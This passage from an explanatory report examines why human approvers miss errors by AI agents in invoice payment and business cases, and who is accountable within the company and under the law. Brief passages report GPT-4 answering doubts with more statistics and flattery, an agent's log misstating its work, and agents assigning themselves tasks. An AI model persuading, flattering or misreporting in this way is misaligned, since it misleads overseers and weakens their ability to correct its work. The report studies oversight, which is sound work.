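Companies usually have a person approve the agent's work to catch such errors, but that person can miss them, as Deloitte's staff did with the Australian report.

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. More time would help an approver who has 400 invoices left at four o'clock, but an approver who has never seen the contract could still approve the wrong amount.

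### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong payment because the agent recommended it, or to overlook a problem because the agent didn't flag it. Both can happen even when the reviewer has the evidence in front of them.

Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated this with 27 radiologists, who rated 40 breast X-rays with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

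The bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A junior colleague's wrong draft would presumably mislead a reviewer too, but an agent can produce 10,000 drafts a month, far more than a junior colleague could.

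Other experiments have found a much smaller effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants completed an identification task on their own, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The effect was probably smaller partly because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, although the tasks differ too much between experiments to be sure. Someone who approves payments normally sees the agent's proposal first.

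Effort also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In payment software, approving an invoice often takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason and then emailing the supplier.

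### Consultants who did better without AI

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business analysis problem chosen so that GPT-4 would answer it wrongly but convincingly. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in his newsletter One Useful Thing that 84% of the consultants without AI solved the problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. He adds that such a problem was hard to find because the model was surprisingly capable.

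The researchers had looked for a task that AI does badly, so the result doesn't show that AI makes consultants worse in general. But these consultants evidently had the expertise, since most of those who worked alone got the answer right.

Several of the same researchers later examined how 72 of the firm's consultants tried to verify GPT-4's advice on which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh describes their analysis of 4,339 prompts in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, the model replied with more statistics in its favour. Further questions brought apologies and flattery, but the same conclusion. A director who asks an agent whether its savings estimate is sound may likewise get a longer argument and no new evidence.

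GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might well solve both problems, but newer experiments suggest that human reviewers have changed less than the models.

### How quickly attention fades

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that an automatic check detected, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the check missed. Participants could read, run and change the code, and the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions.

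Participants fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers whether they are sure is a poor test. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. On the tasks where they found it, they also spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading, so a company that measures its reviewers' diligence by their clicks would probably rank them wrongly.

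Participants also caught hidden errors more often straight after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 in that position, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and visible failures made no overall difference to detection across the rest of the session, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer's suspicion may fade within minutes.

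In a payables department, errors are usually much further apart. If 1% of invoices are wrong and an approver handles 50 a day, about 60% of days contain no errors. On those days, someone who approves every invoice without reading it makes no mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

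If about 1% of items contain an error, and a two-minute check catches 60% of those errors, a reviewer works about five and a half hours for each error found. That time is wasted if the error is worth €20, but well spent if it stops an €800,000 payment that should have been €400,000.

### Ten thousand invoices a month

Even a reviewer who wants to read everything can run out of time. Suppose agents process 10,000 invoices a month and make errors in 100 of them. A reviewer who approves every invoice is right 99% of the time but misses all 100 errors.

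A more careful reviewer finds 60 of the 100 errors but also wrongly holds 198 (2%) of the 9,900 correct invoices. This reviewer is right only 97.6% of the time. A company that looks at accuracy alone would rate this reviewer below one who doesn't read the invoices.

The company should look at the detection rate instead, which is the share of wrong invoices that the reviewer catches:

Errors left = invoices × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

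With a detection rate of 30%, 70 errors remain. With 60%, 40 remain, and with 90%, only 10.

The share of errors a reviewer catches in a quiet month may not hold in a busy one. Suppose the reviewer has time to check 5,000 invoices a month carefully, at just under two minutes each, catches 80% of the errors in them, and approves the rest unread.

| Invoices a month | Wrong | Caught | Detection rate | Errors left |
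|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 160 |

The volume grows fourfold and the number of missed errors grows sixteenfold. Approval fatigue could make this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who face repeated approval requests check less and less carefully until they approve by reflex. If that happened here, the reviewer would catch fewer than 40 errors.

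Real reviewers don't divide their work so neatly, and research hasn't established how steeply detection falls. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that findings conflict even on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Reviewers will, however, miss every error in the invoices they don't open.

### Code review at a software company

The best measurements of review under a growing workload come from software development, where a colleague normally looks at each code change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers worked at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that they should double their output with AI.

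By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

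The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the invoice table, where the number of careful checks stays the same and the extra work is approved with little scrutiny. Some approvals without comment were surely careful too, because a reviewer who reads a change and finds nothing wrong has little to write.

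Other evidence suggests that the company isn't unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Each AI-written change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

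Lighter review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow up AI-written changes with fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

A finance director should be careful when comparing invoice approval with code review. AI made code faster to write, so reviewers received more of it, but a payables agent doesn't cause suppliers to send more invoices. Each approver's load would rise mainly if the company cut staff after automating. Business cases are more like code, because managers will ask for more of them when an agent can write one in minutes.

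The flat reversal rate is even less reassuring for payments. Developers can often undo a faulty change quickly, and running the program may expose the fault. But a company may never recover a wrong payment, and an overstated saving can go unnoticed for years.

### Reading the agent's account of its work

Code reviewers at least see the code, but a payment approver often sees an amount, a due date and the word "matched", all of which come from the agent.

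Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web agent on three tasks at once. The participants could read a log of its steps and look at screenshots. One task, a small business case, was to find how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

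In a second study, also with 12 people, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. The sample could have been too small to detect a modest improvement, but reviewers evidently still need to check the work itself, even when they have a better summary of it.

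A log also can't show a reviewer what the agent never considered. The log for the packaging line would list every step in estimating the savings, but it wouldn't show that the agent hadn't considered the cost of a repair. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewers can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at the output.

Reviewers need time to check the sources they are given, so the volume of work becomes a problem again. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on audit work and found that they finished tasks considerably faster than auditors. It also notes that the value of this speed depends partly on how easily auditors can review the results. If an auditor has to find and reopen every document, much of the time saved is lost.

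### Reviewers who have never done the work

Opening the contract helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more errors. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so training staff to use an agent may do little to help them check its work.

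In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, Murray (2025) reports that Choi and Xie combined their survey of accountants with data from 79 firms that use AI accounting software. They found that senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when the system had marked it as uncertain.

These studies compare people who already differed in skill, so they don't show that using AI makes people less skilled. The evidence that it does is weaker. Mollick describes a separate experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgement.

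A payables department could lose expertise without any individual getting worse. Clerks learn what a supplier's normal invoices look like by processing hundreds of them. If an agent processes them instead, the next generation of approvers won't have that knowledge. The company may not notice for years, because its current approvers learned the work before it started using an agent.

### Two approvers

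Companies often respond to missed errors by requiring a second signature. If each approver catches 60% of errors, each misses 40%. As long as their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past both is:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

If two approvers each miss 40 of the month's 100 wrong invoices, and their misses are independent, 16 get past both. If they miss the same invoices, all 40 get through, and the second approval catches no additional errors.

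Misses can coincide even when the approvers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden error in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% at the hardest. Suppose half of a company's errors are as easy as the first and half as hard as the second. A single approver then misses 58.5% on average. Squaring this suggests that 34% would get past two approvers, but the correct calculation treats the two kinds of error separately:

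(0.25² + 0.92²) ÷ 2 = 45%

The second approver catches many of the easy errors that the first one missed, but hardly any of the difficult ones.

Approvers who look at the same screen are even more likely to miss the same error. If the agent proposes the mistaken €800,000 payment for the packaging line, the head of purchasing and the finance director may both see an order with that amount outstanding and the status "matched", and approve the payment without opening the invoice.

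Two approvers may also check less because each relies on the other. If that lowers each one's detection rate from 60% to 35%, 42% of errors get past both, even when their misses are independent. A single approver who caught 60% would let through only 40%. When a company reviews a business case, the same reliance can extend to every department involved. The directors assume that finance has tested the savings, and finance assumes that production knows its own overtime.

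None of these experiments tested pairs of approvers, so the size of this effect is a guess. The programming experiment offers indirect evidence, since participants let 43 hidden errors through after an automatic check had passed, even though they knew the check's limits. But every hidden error came with a passed check, so it is unknown how many they would have caught without it.

### When review helps

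Much of the research may understate how well reviewers perform at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. In all of the other four, experts did tasks that fitted their own jobs. The radiologists are a reason not to rely on this pattern too much, since they were also experts, and reading X-rays is part of their job.

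Feedback seems to help reviewers catch errors, but approvers in a company rarely find out what they missed. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the last three. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain may come from practice.

Visible warnings also help, although an approver may then trust whatever carries no warning. Some systems withhold low-confidence answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians in which withholding answers reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives (real problems that go undetected).

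The accounting research gives the most relevant evidence that people and AI work well together. Accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, and their firms kept records that were 12% more detailed. But more detailed records don't necessarily contain fewer errors, and the firms had chosen to use AI, so they may already have been better run. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) registered a plan to address this selection problem with an experiment on about 300 accountants, some with AI and some without.

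It is less clear whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

The invoice example shows how both can be true. The agent alone leaves 100 errors among 10,000 invoices. A reviewer who corrects 60 of them leaves 40, so the agent and reviewer together do better than the agent alone. But if the reviewer also overwrites 2% of the correct invoices with wrong figures, that adds 198 errors, for a total of 238, and the company would have done better without the review. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer introduces errors into fewer than 60 of the 9,900 correct invoices, or about 0.6%.

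If the agent got 20% of invoices wrong instead, the same reviewer would correct 1,200 and could spoil up to 15% of the correct ones before review introduced more errors than it removed. Review is therefore more likely to help when the agent makes many errors. Reviewers also do less harm if they hold a doubtful invoice and ask about it instead of changing it, because a mistaken hold only delays payment.

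Human review can also look more effective than it is when blocking work counts as a success. A finance team that held every invoice, for example, would never pay a wrong one. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which had three experts grade 280 runs of AI-assisted research, concludes that human oversight makes such work reliable. When the supervising researcher refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the experiment counted the refusal as a success. That is reasonable for a flawed study, but a very strict supervisor would also score well while publishing almost nothing.

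Reviewers are most likely to improve on an agent's work when they have information that the agent lacks. For example, a shift supervisor who remembers waiting for packaging film can correct the stoppage figure in the packaging line draft, even if they are no better at arithmetic than the agent.

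## Who is responsible inside the company

When an error gets past the reviewers, someone in the company has to answer for it. It is hard to say who when several departments and their agents have each done a small part of the work.

Suppose the legal department's agent reads that the last €400,000 for the packaging line must wait for the signed acceptance certificate, but sends the finance agent only a short note: "Final instalment due 30 June, acceptance test pending." The note mentions the test but no longer says that payment depends on it, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. The finance agent puts the payment on a list with 199 others. A finance manager approves the list in 40 minutes, and treasury releases the money. Two weeks later the line fails its test, but the supplier already has the full €1.2 million.

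### Six candidates and three questions

At least six people or groups could answer for this payment. For each, the table shows whether they knew about the problem, could have stopped the payment, and had the authority and time to do so.

| Candidate | Did they know? | Could they have stopped it? | Did they have the authority and time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager who clicked approve | No, the list showed only "matched" and a due date | Yes, by opening the contract | Authority yes, but 12 seconds per payment |
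| Process owner | Not about this payment, but could have known that agents' notes lose conditions | Yes, by making the certificate a blocker | Time yes, authority only if legal and finance must follow the owner's rules |
| Employee who configured the finance agent | Knew that the agent relied on the note | Yes, by having it look for the certificate | Time yes, but perhaps no authority to add a payment rule |
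| Legal department | Knew the condition, but nobody there read the note | Yes, by entering the condition in the ERP system | Yes for the condition, no for the payment |
| Finance chief | No | Only indirectly, through staffing and approval rules | Authority yes, but no time for single payments |
| Software supplier | Not about the contract, but perhaps about the weakness | Perhaps, with safer default settings | No authority over the company's payments |

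Almost everyone could have stopped the payment, so asking who could have stopped it does little to establish who is responsible. Nobody who knew that this payment was premature also had the authority and time to hold it.

The process owner is mostly accountable for the fact that the company could pay without a certificate at all, provided that legal and finance have to follow the owner's rules. The owner had months to think about that risk, and a few test cases would have shown that conditions get lost when agents pass notes to each other. If legal and finance don't have to follow the rules, the accountability moves up to whoever created the role without giving it the power it needed, probably the finance chief.

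The finance manager has only a partial excuse, because a €400,000 payment was probably the largest on the list and someone with 40 minutes could have checked it first.

### Many hands

Companies had difficulty deciding who was responsible for errors long before they had agents. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and how freely they acted.

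Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, holds a person inside an organisation responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. The responsible person is easier to identify when the outcome is described narrowly. Nobody in particular caused "the loss of our leverage over the supplier", but a specific person failed to enter the payment condition in the ERP system.

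Ignorance also does not always excuse a process owner. Thompson argues that some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Agents often report conditions as mere remarks, so a process owner should have guarded against that error even without foreseeing this particular note about this instalment.

Even so, the harm can be out of proportion to any one person's mistake. A short note, a missing setting and a quick click are small mistakes, but together they make the company lose control of €400,000. Thompson proposes investigating what individuals did, separating their mistakes from faults in the organisation, and then appointing named overseers who must monitor and correct the organisation's design. If the same thing happens again, everyone knows whom to ask. He admits the irony of involving even more people, and he insists on creating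 new posts rather than adding the duty to existing jobs.

His example of how not to investigate is the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", which did not identify the office that had to change. A company that writes "the condition was not passed on" in its incident report has the same problem.

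### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, a company may not trace an error back to the decision to let the agent rely on a note. That decision is months old and may not be in any record, while the finance manager's name is in the audit trail next to the payment.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in accidents with automated systems in which a person with little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

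One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. But managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had built a control room in which the operators could not see what was happening. Elish argues that the focus on the operators hid the part played by the managers and designers, without claiming that the operators did everything right.

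A finance manager who sees "matched" is in a similar position. Outdated rules can make this worse. Elish notes that US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although automation now does much of the flying. Many approval policies were probably written when a clerk prepared each payment and could explain it.

Operators don't always take the blame for a failure. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause, and that the operators had no way to see the malfunction. Operators seem more likely to be blamed straight after a well-publicised accident. A company therefore has reason to trace how the work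 was handed off before it disciplines the person who clicked the button.

Elish's evidence comes from a handful of famous accidents, and the press played a large part in assigning blame for them. Newspapers don't cover an instalment paid too early. But the managers who investigate it may be the ones who decided how many payments one person approves, which would give them a reason to blame the approver and look no further.

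### A gap, or too many people to ask

Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody we can fairly blame for what certain machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

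This arrangement fails when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not predict what the lift would learn, and the operator never told it to do this. Matthias concludes that the traditional rules leave a gap in responsibility, because nobody had enough control over the lift.

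He also considers having an expert verify every output of a machine that diagnoses cancer, but objects that the machine is meant for places where no expert is available. Payments raise a similar problem, because a manager who checked all 200 against the contracts would repeat most of the agent's work.

The argument fits a payment agent only in part. Such an agent usually runs on a model its developer has already trained, and it doesn't keep learning as the lift does. Anyone who has tested the agents can predict that some notes will leave out a condition, though not which ones. So there may be a responsibility gap for a single error, but hardly for the decision to let agents pay without a further check.

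Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to this debate into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps. That may be right for terrible choices that no person should have to carry, but paying an invoice is not such a choice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become so diffuse that it loses its force. Its examples include agents whose owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies, whereas a manufacturer's payables agent at least has an owner who can be identified.

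Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives companies the most useful reply, arguing that there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. In his account, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation.

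Kiener extends this to harms with several causes. In one example, an engineer's software speeds a car up when the fog seems to clear, the owner has fitted tyres with less grip, and the car would not have crashed without both. Each must answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. By this reasoning, the six candidates do not split responsibility for the premature payment between them, so the head of legal and the finance manager each owe a full explanation.

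Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest, because Kiener asks who owes an explanation and Matthias asks who can justly be held responsible or liable. Six people can owe an explanation even if none of them deserves punishment. A company also needs someone with a duty to prevent the next error, however many people can explain the last one. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm in systems of many agents, cites research that treats the lack of this duty as a separate gap, alongside gaps in blame, moral accountability and public accountability. It adds that blame and public accountability both depend on a record of what the agents did. For example, if nobody has kept the legal agent's note, the finance manager can't show what was missing from it.

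### The checks that disappeared

Before the company used agents, people with different concerns would have handled the last instalment. The payables clerk would have looked for the certificate, failed to find it and phoned engineering. Someone in treasury might have asked why such a large payment was going out before the end of the quarter. No manual listed these checks, so a company that automates only the written procedure loses them without noticing.

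Under the old arrangement, which had its own failures, any department could stop a payment by refusing it. When agents handle a payment all the way from the contract to the bank, those checks disappear unless someone replaces them. In a TechRadar opinion article, *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, a manager at UiPath, which sells automation software, points out that a senior manager can then remain responsible for an outcome without the evidence to understand it.

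An orchestrator does not fill the gap by itself. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, observe that orchestrators in software development confirm that each agent has reported its task as finished, which does not confirm that the work is right. In the example, legal and finance had both completed their tasks, but the condition had been lost.

Romanchuk and Bondar define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They compare two rates:

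Load = G ÷ H

Here G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a person can properly verify in that time. If the finance manager needs four minutes to compare a payment with its contract, H is 10 in a 40-minute session. With 200 payments on the list, the load (G/H) is 20. A second manager would halve it to 10, which is still far too high. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that above some threshold, approval becomes a ritual, and that additional automated checks speed this up because the approver reads the green ticks instead of the contract.

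Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements to support this argument. They don't estimate where the threshold lies, and they assume that approval collapses suddenly rather than gradually getting worse. They also write mainly about software releases, although they include payments in their argument. Their point about extra checks holds for checks that only display a tick, but a check that blocks the payment until the certificate exists works even if the manager isn't paying attention.

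The vacuum is also smaller than the definition implies. Whoever decided that one manager should approve 200 payments in 40 minutes had the authority and the time to think that decision over, even though nobody could understand all the payments that quickly. Romanchuk and Bondar likewise propose making someone responsible for the batch or the whole system, since nobody can truly be responsible for each decision in it.

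Before automating handoffs between departments, a company could ask each department why it has refused payments in the past. For each reason, it could then either set the software to block such payments or assign a named person to check for them.

### Four ways to assign accountability

A single process owner is the only candidate whose job covers the gap between legal and finance, where this error arose. This person can see that the process failed even though both agents worked as intended, and is the closest match to Thompson's overseer. However, the process owner may lack authority. The head of legal rarely reports to them, and someone who answers for six departments but can't instruct any of them could easily become the next crumple zone. Thompson also warns that when a leader ritually "takes responsibility", the search for other causes often ends early.

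Others would name an owner for each agent, so that if one starts paying wrong amounts on a Friday evening, someone knows they may switch it off at once. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to stop them. But naming an owner for each agent works badly for errors that arise between agents. The owner of the legal agent can say that the test was indeed pending, and the owner of the finance agent can say that the agent followed the note. The practitioners also find it hard to oversee every agent, and in a company with dozens of them, one person may soon own twenty.

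Making the approver accountable has two advantages. Companies already record who approved what, and the approver is among the last people who can hold back the money. Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice software, takes this view in an interview with PYMNTS, saying that accountability ultimately stays with the individual transaction even when AI does more of the work around it. This is sensible for the three instalments on the packaging line, but at 10,000 invoices a month it makes a named person accountable for decisions that nobody has examined.

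Departments could also share accountability by contract, each making specific promises to the others. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that sufficiently detailed promises make it possible to find where a system of many agents failed. Legal could promise to enter every payment condition in the ERP system within two days of signing, and finance could promise not to pay while a condition is open. In the example, one could then see from the record that legal had broken its promise. But promises cover only what someone foresaw. If an engineer signed the wrong certificate by mistake, legal and finance would both have kept their promises. The paper accepts that responsibility in a chain of many agents may have no single endpoint.

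These proposals can be combined if each covers part of the work. Promises between departments suit the handoffs, agent owners suit the daily running of the software, and approvers can answer for a small number of large payments. The process owner should answer for everything else, and needs the authority to stop payments and to set rules that bind legal and finance. A company too small for all these roles should keep the process owner, because the other three leave nobody responsible for problems that fall between departments.

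### What finance chiefs and surveys report

Finance chiefs who discuss this publicly tend to say they remain accountable. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software says "the CFO remains accountable" because his name is on the financial statements. He would want a person to approve accounting entries that AI prepares before he considered giving it more autonomy. Irina Berkon, finance chief of Metallicus, would let an agent prepare or initiate a payment request but not approve and execute it, and would keep human approval for large or unusual payments. Both work for companies that sell financial technology, so they have an interest in presenting it as controllable.

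Paqvalén's statement makes clear who explains a wrong number to the board, but not who should have looked for the certificate. A finance chief can't have checked everything, even if they are responsible for all of it.

Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, told The Daily Upside that his company of almost 750 employees has four people in accounting and three in financial planning. He said Claude generates much of their work, from bank reconciliations to forecasts. In a team of four, the person who sets up an agent can easily end up approving its results. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino advises companies to avoid this overlap.

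Surveys give a broader picture but less detail about finance. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,102 people in many industries. Ten per cent agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority, and 35% expected this in three years. The report describes the difference as 250% growth in authority, but the growth is in the share of people who agree with a statement, and most of it is a forecast. The consultancy BCG sponsored the research and sells advice on such changes.

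Among organisations that already use agents extensively, 58% expected to change their governance structures within three years, and 45% expected fewer layers of middle management. These changes may conflict, because middle managers approve the payment lists, own the processes and know whom to phone in engineering. A company that removes them also removes most of the people it could name in a responsibility table.

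In a more recent survey cited in the UiPath manager's article, 48% of executives in British financial services report that their firms use agentic AI, and more than a quarter report limited or no controls to ensure legal compliance. The article does not name the survey, and UiPath sells such controls. Neither survey shows whom companies have named as responsible for their agents.

### Who answers for the packaging line

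The table below assigns each matter to one person or body, who answers for it and has the power to act on it. Another company could choose different people or bodies, but anyone named without that power would only be a scapegoat. The table omits the software supplier because what it owes the company depends on their contract and the law.

For the premature payment, the head of legal would answer for the condition never reaching the ERP system, the process owner for the finance agent being able to pay without a certificate, and the finance manager for approving €400,000 without asking to see one.

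| Matter | Who does the work | Who answers for it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in the business case | Drafting agent; finance tests the assumptions | Production manager | Correct or withdraw the proposal |
| Decision to buy | Board | Board | Reject it or ask for other options |
| Supplier's bank details | Purchasing agent; a buyer confirms them by phone | Head of purchasing | Block the supplier record |
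| Payment conditions in the contract | Legal agent; a lawyer compares its entries with the contract | Head of legal | Enter or correct a blocker |
| Acceptance test | Engineers | Head of engineering | Refuse to sign the certificate |
| Invoice check and payment list | Finance agent | Accounts payable manager | Hold an invoice |
| Settings and daily running of the finance agent | IT employee | Named owner of the finance agent | Switch the agent off |
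| Approval of each instalment | Finance manager | Finance manager | Refuse until the evidence is there |
| Release of the money | Treasury employee | Head of treasury | Stop the payment at the bank |
| Choice of software and follow-up of its faults | IT department | Head of IT | Demand a repair or replace the product |
| Handoffs, and anything no other row covers | All departments and their agents | Process owner | Stop payments and set rules that bind every department |
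| Staffing, approval limits and the financial statements | Finance department | Finance chief | Add staff, or reduce the number of payments per approver |

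## Who is liable under the law

A supplier that never received its €400,000 can sue the company without having to work out which department failed. The company may then try to recover its loss from the bank, the person who received the money or the software vendor. All of this depends first on whether the law treats the AI agent's acts as the company's own.

### The agent's acts and the company's

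In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after booking. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in his favour in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the fare he paid and the reduced fare, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*.

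Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. But Moffatt also had to prove that the airline was negligent, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The ruling was also a small-claims decision, which does not bind other courts.

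A German court went further in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic surgery. Neither was a specialist, and the company had never claimed this on its website. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace why it gave a particular answer.

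The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial acts, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. As proof of that control, the court pointed to how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, with a new instruction and a word filter. A manufacturer that adds a blocker the day after a premature payment may likewise show that it could have added one earlier.

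The association sought an injunction, which does not require proof of fault under unfair competition law, so the ruling doesn't settle when a company owes damages. The ruling was also not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether others share the blame.

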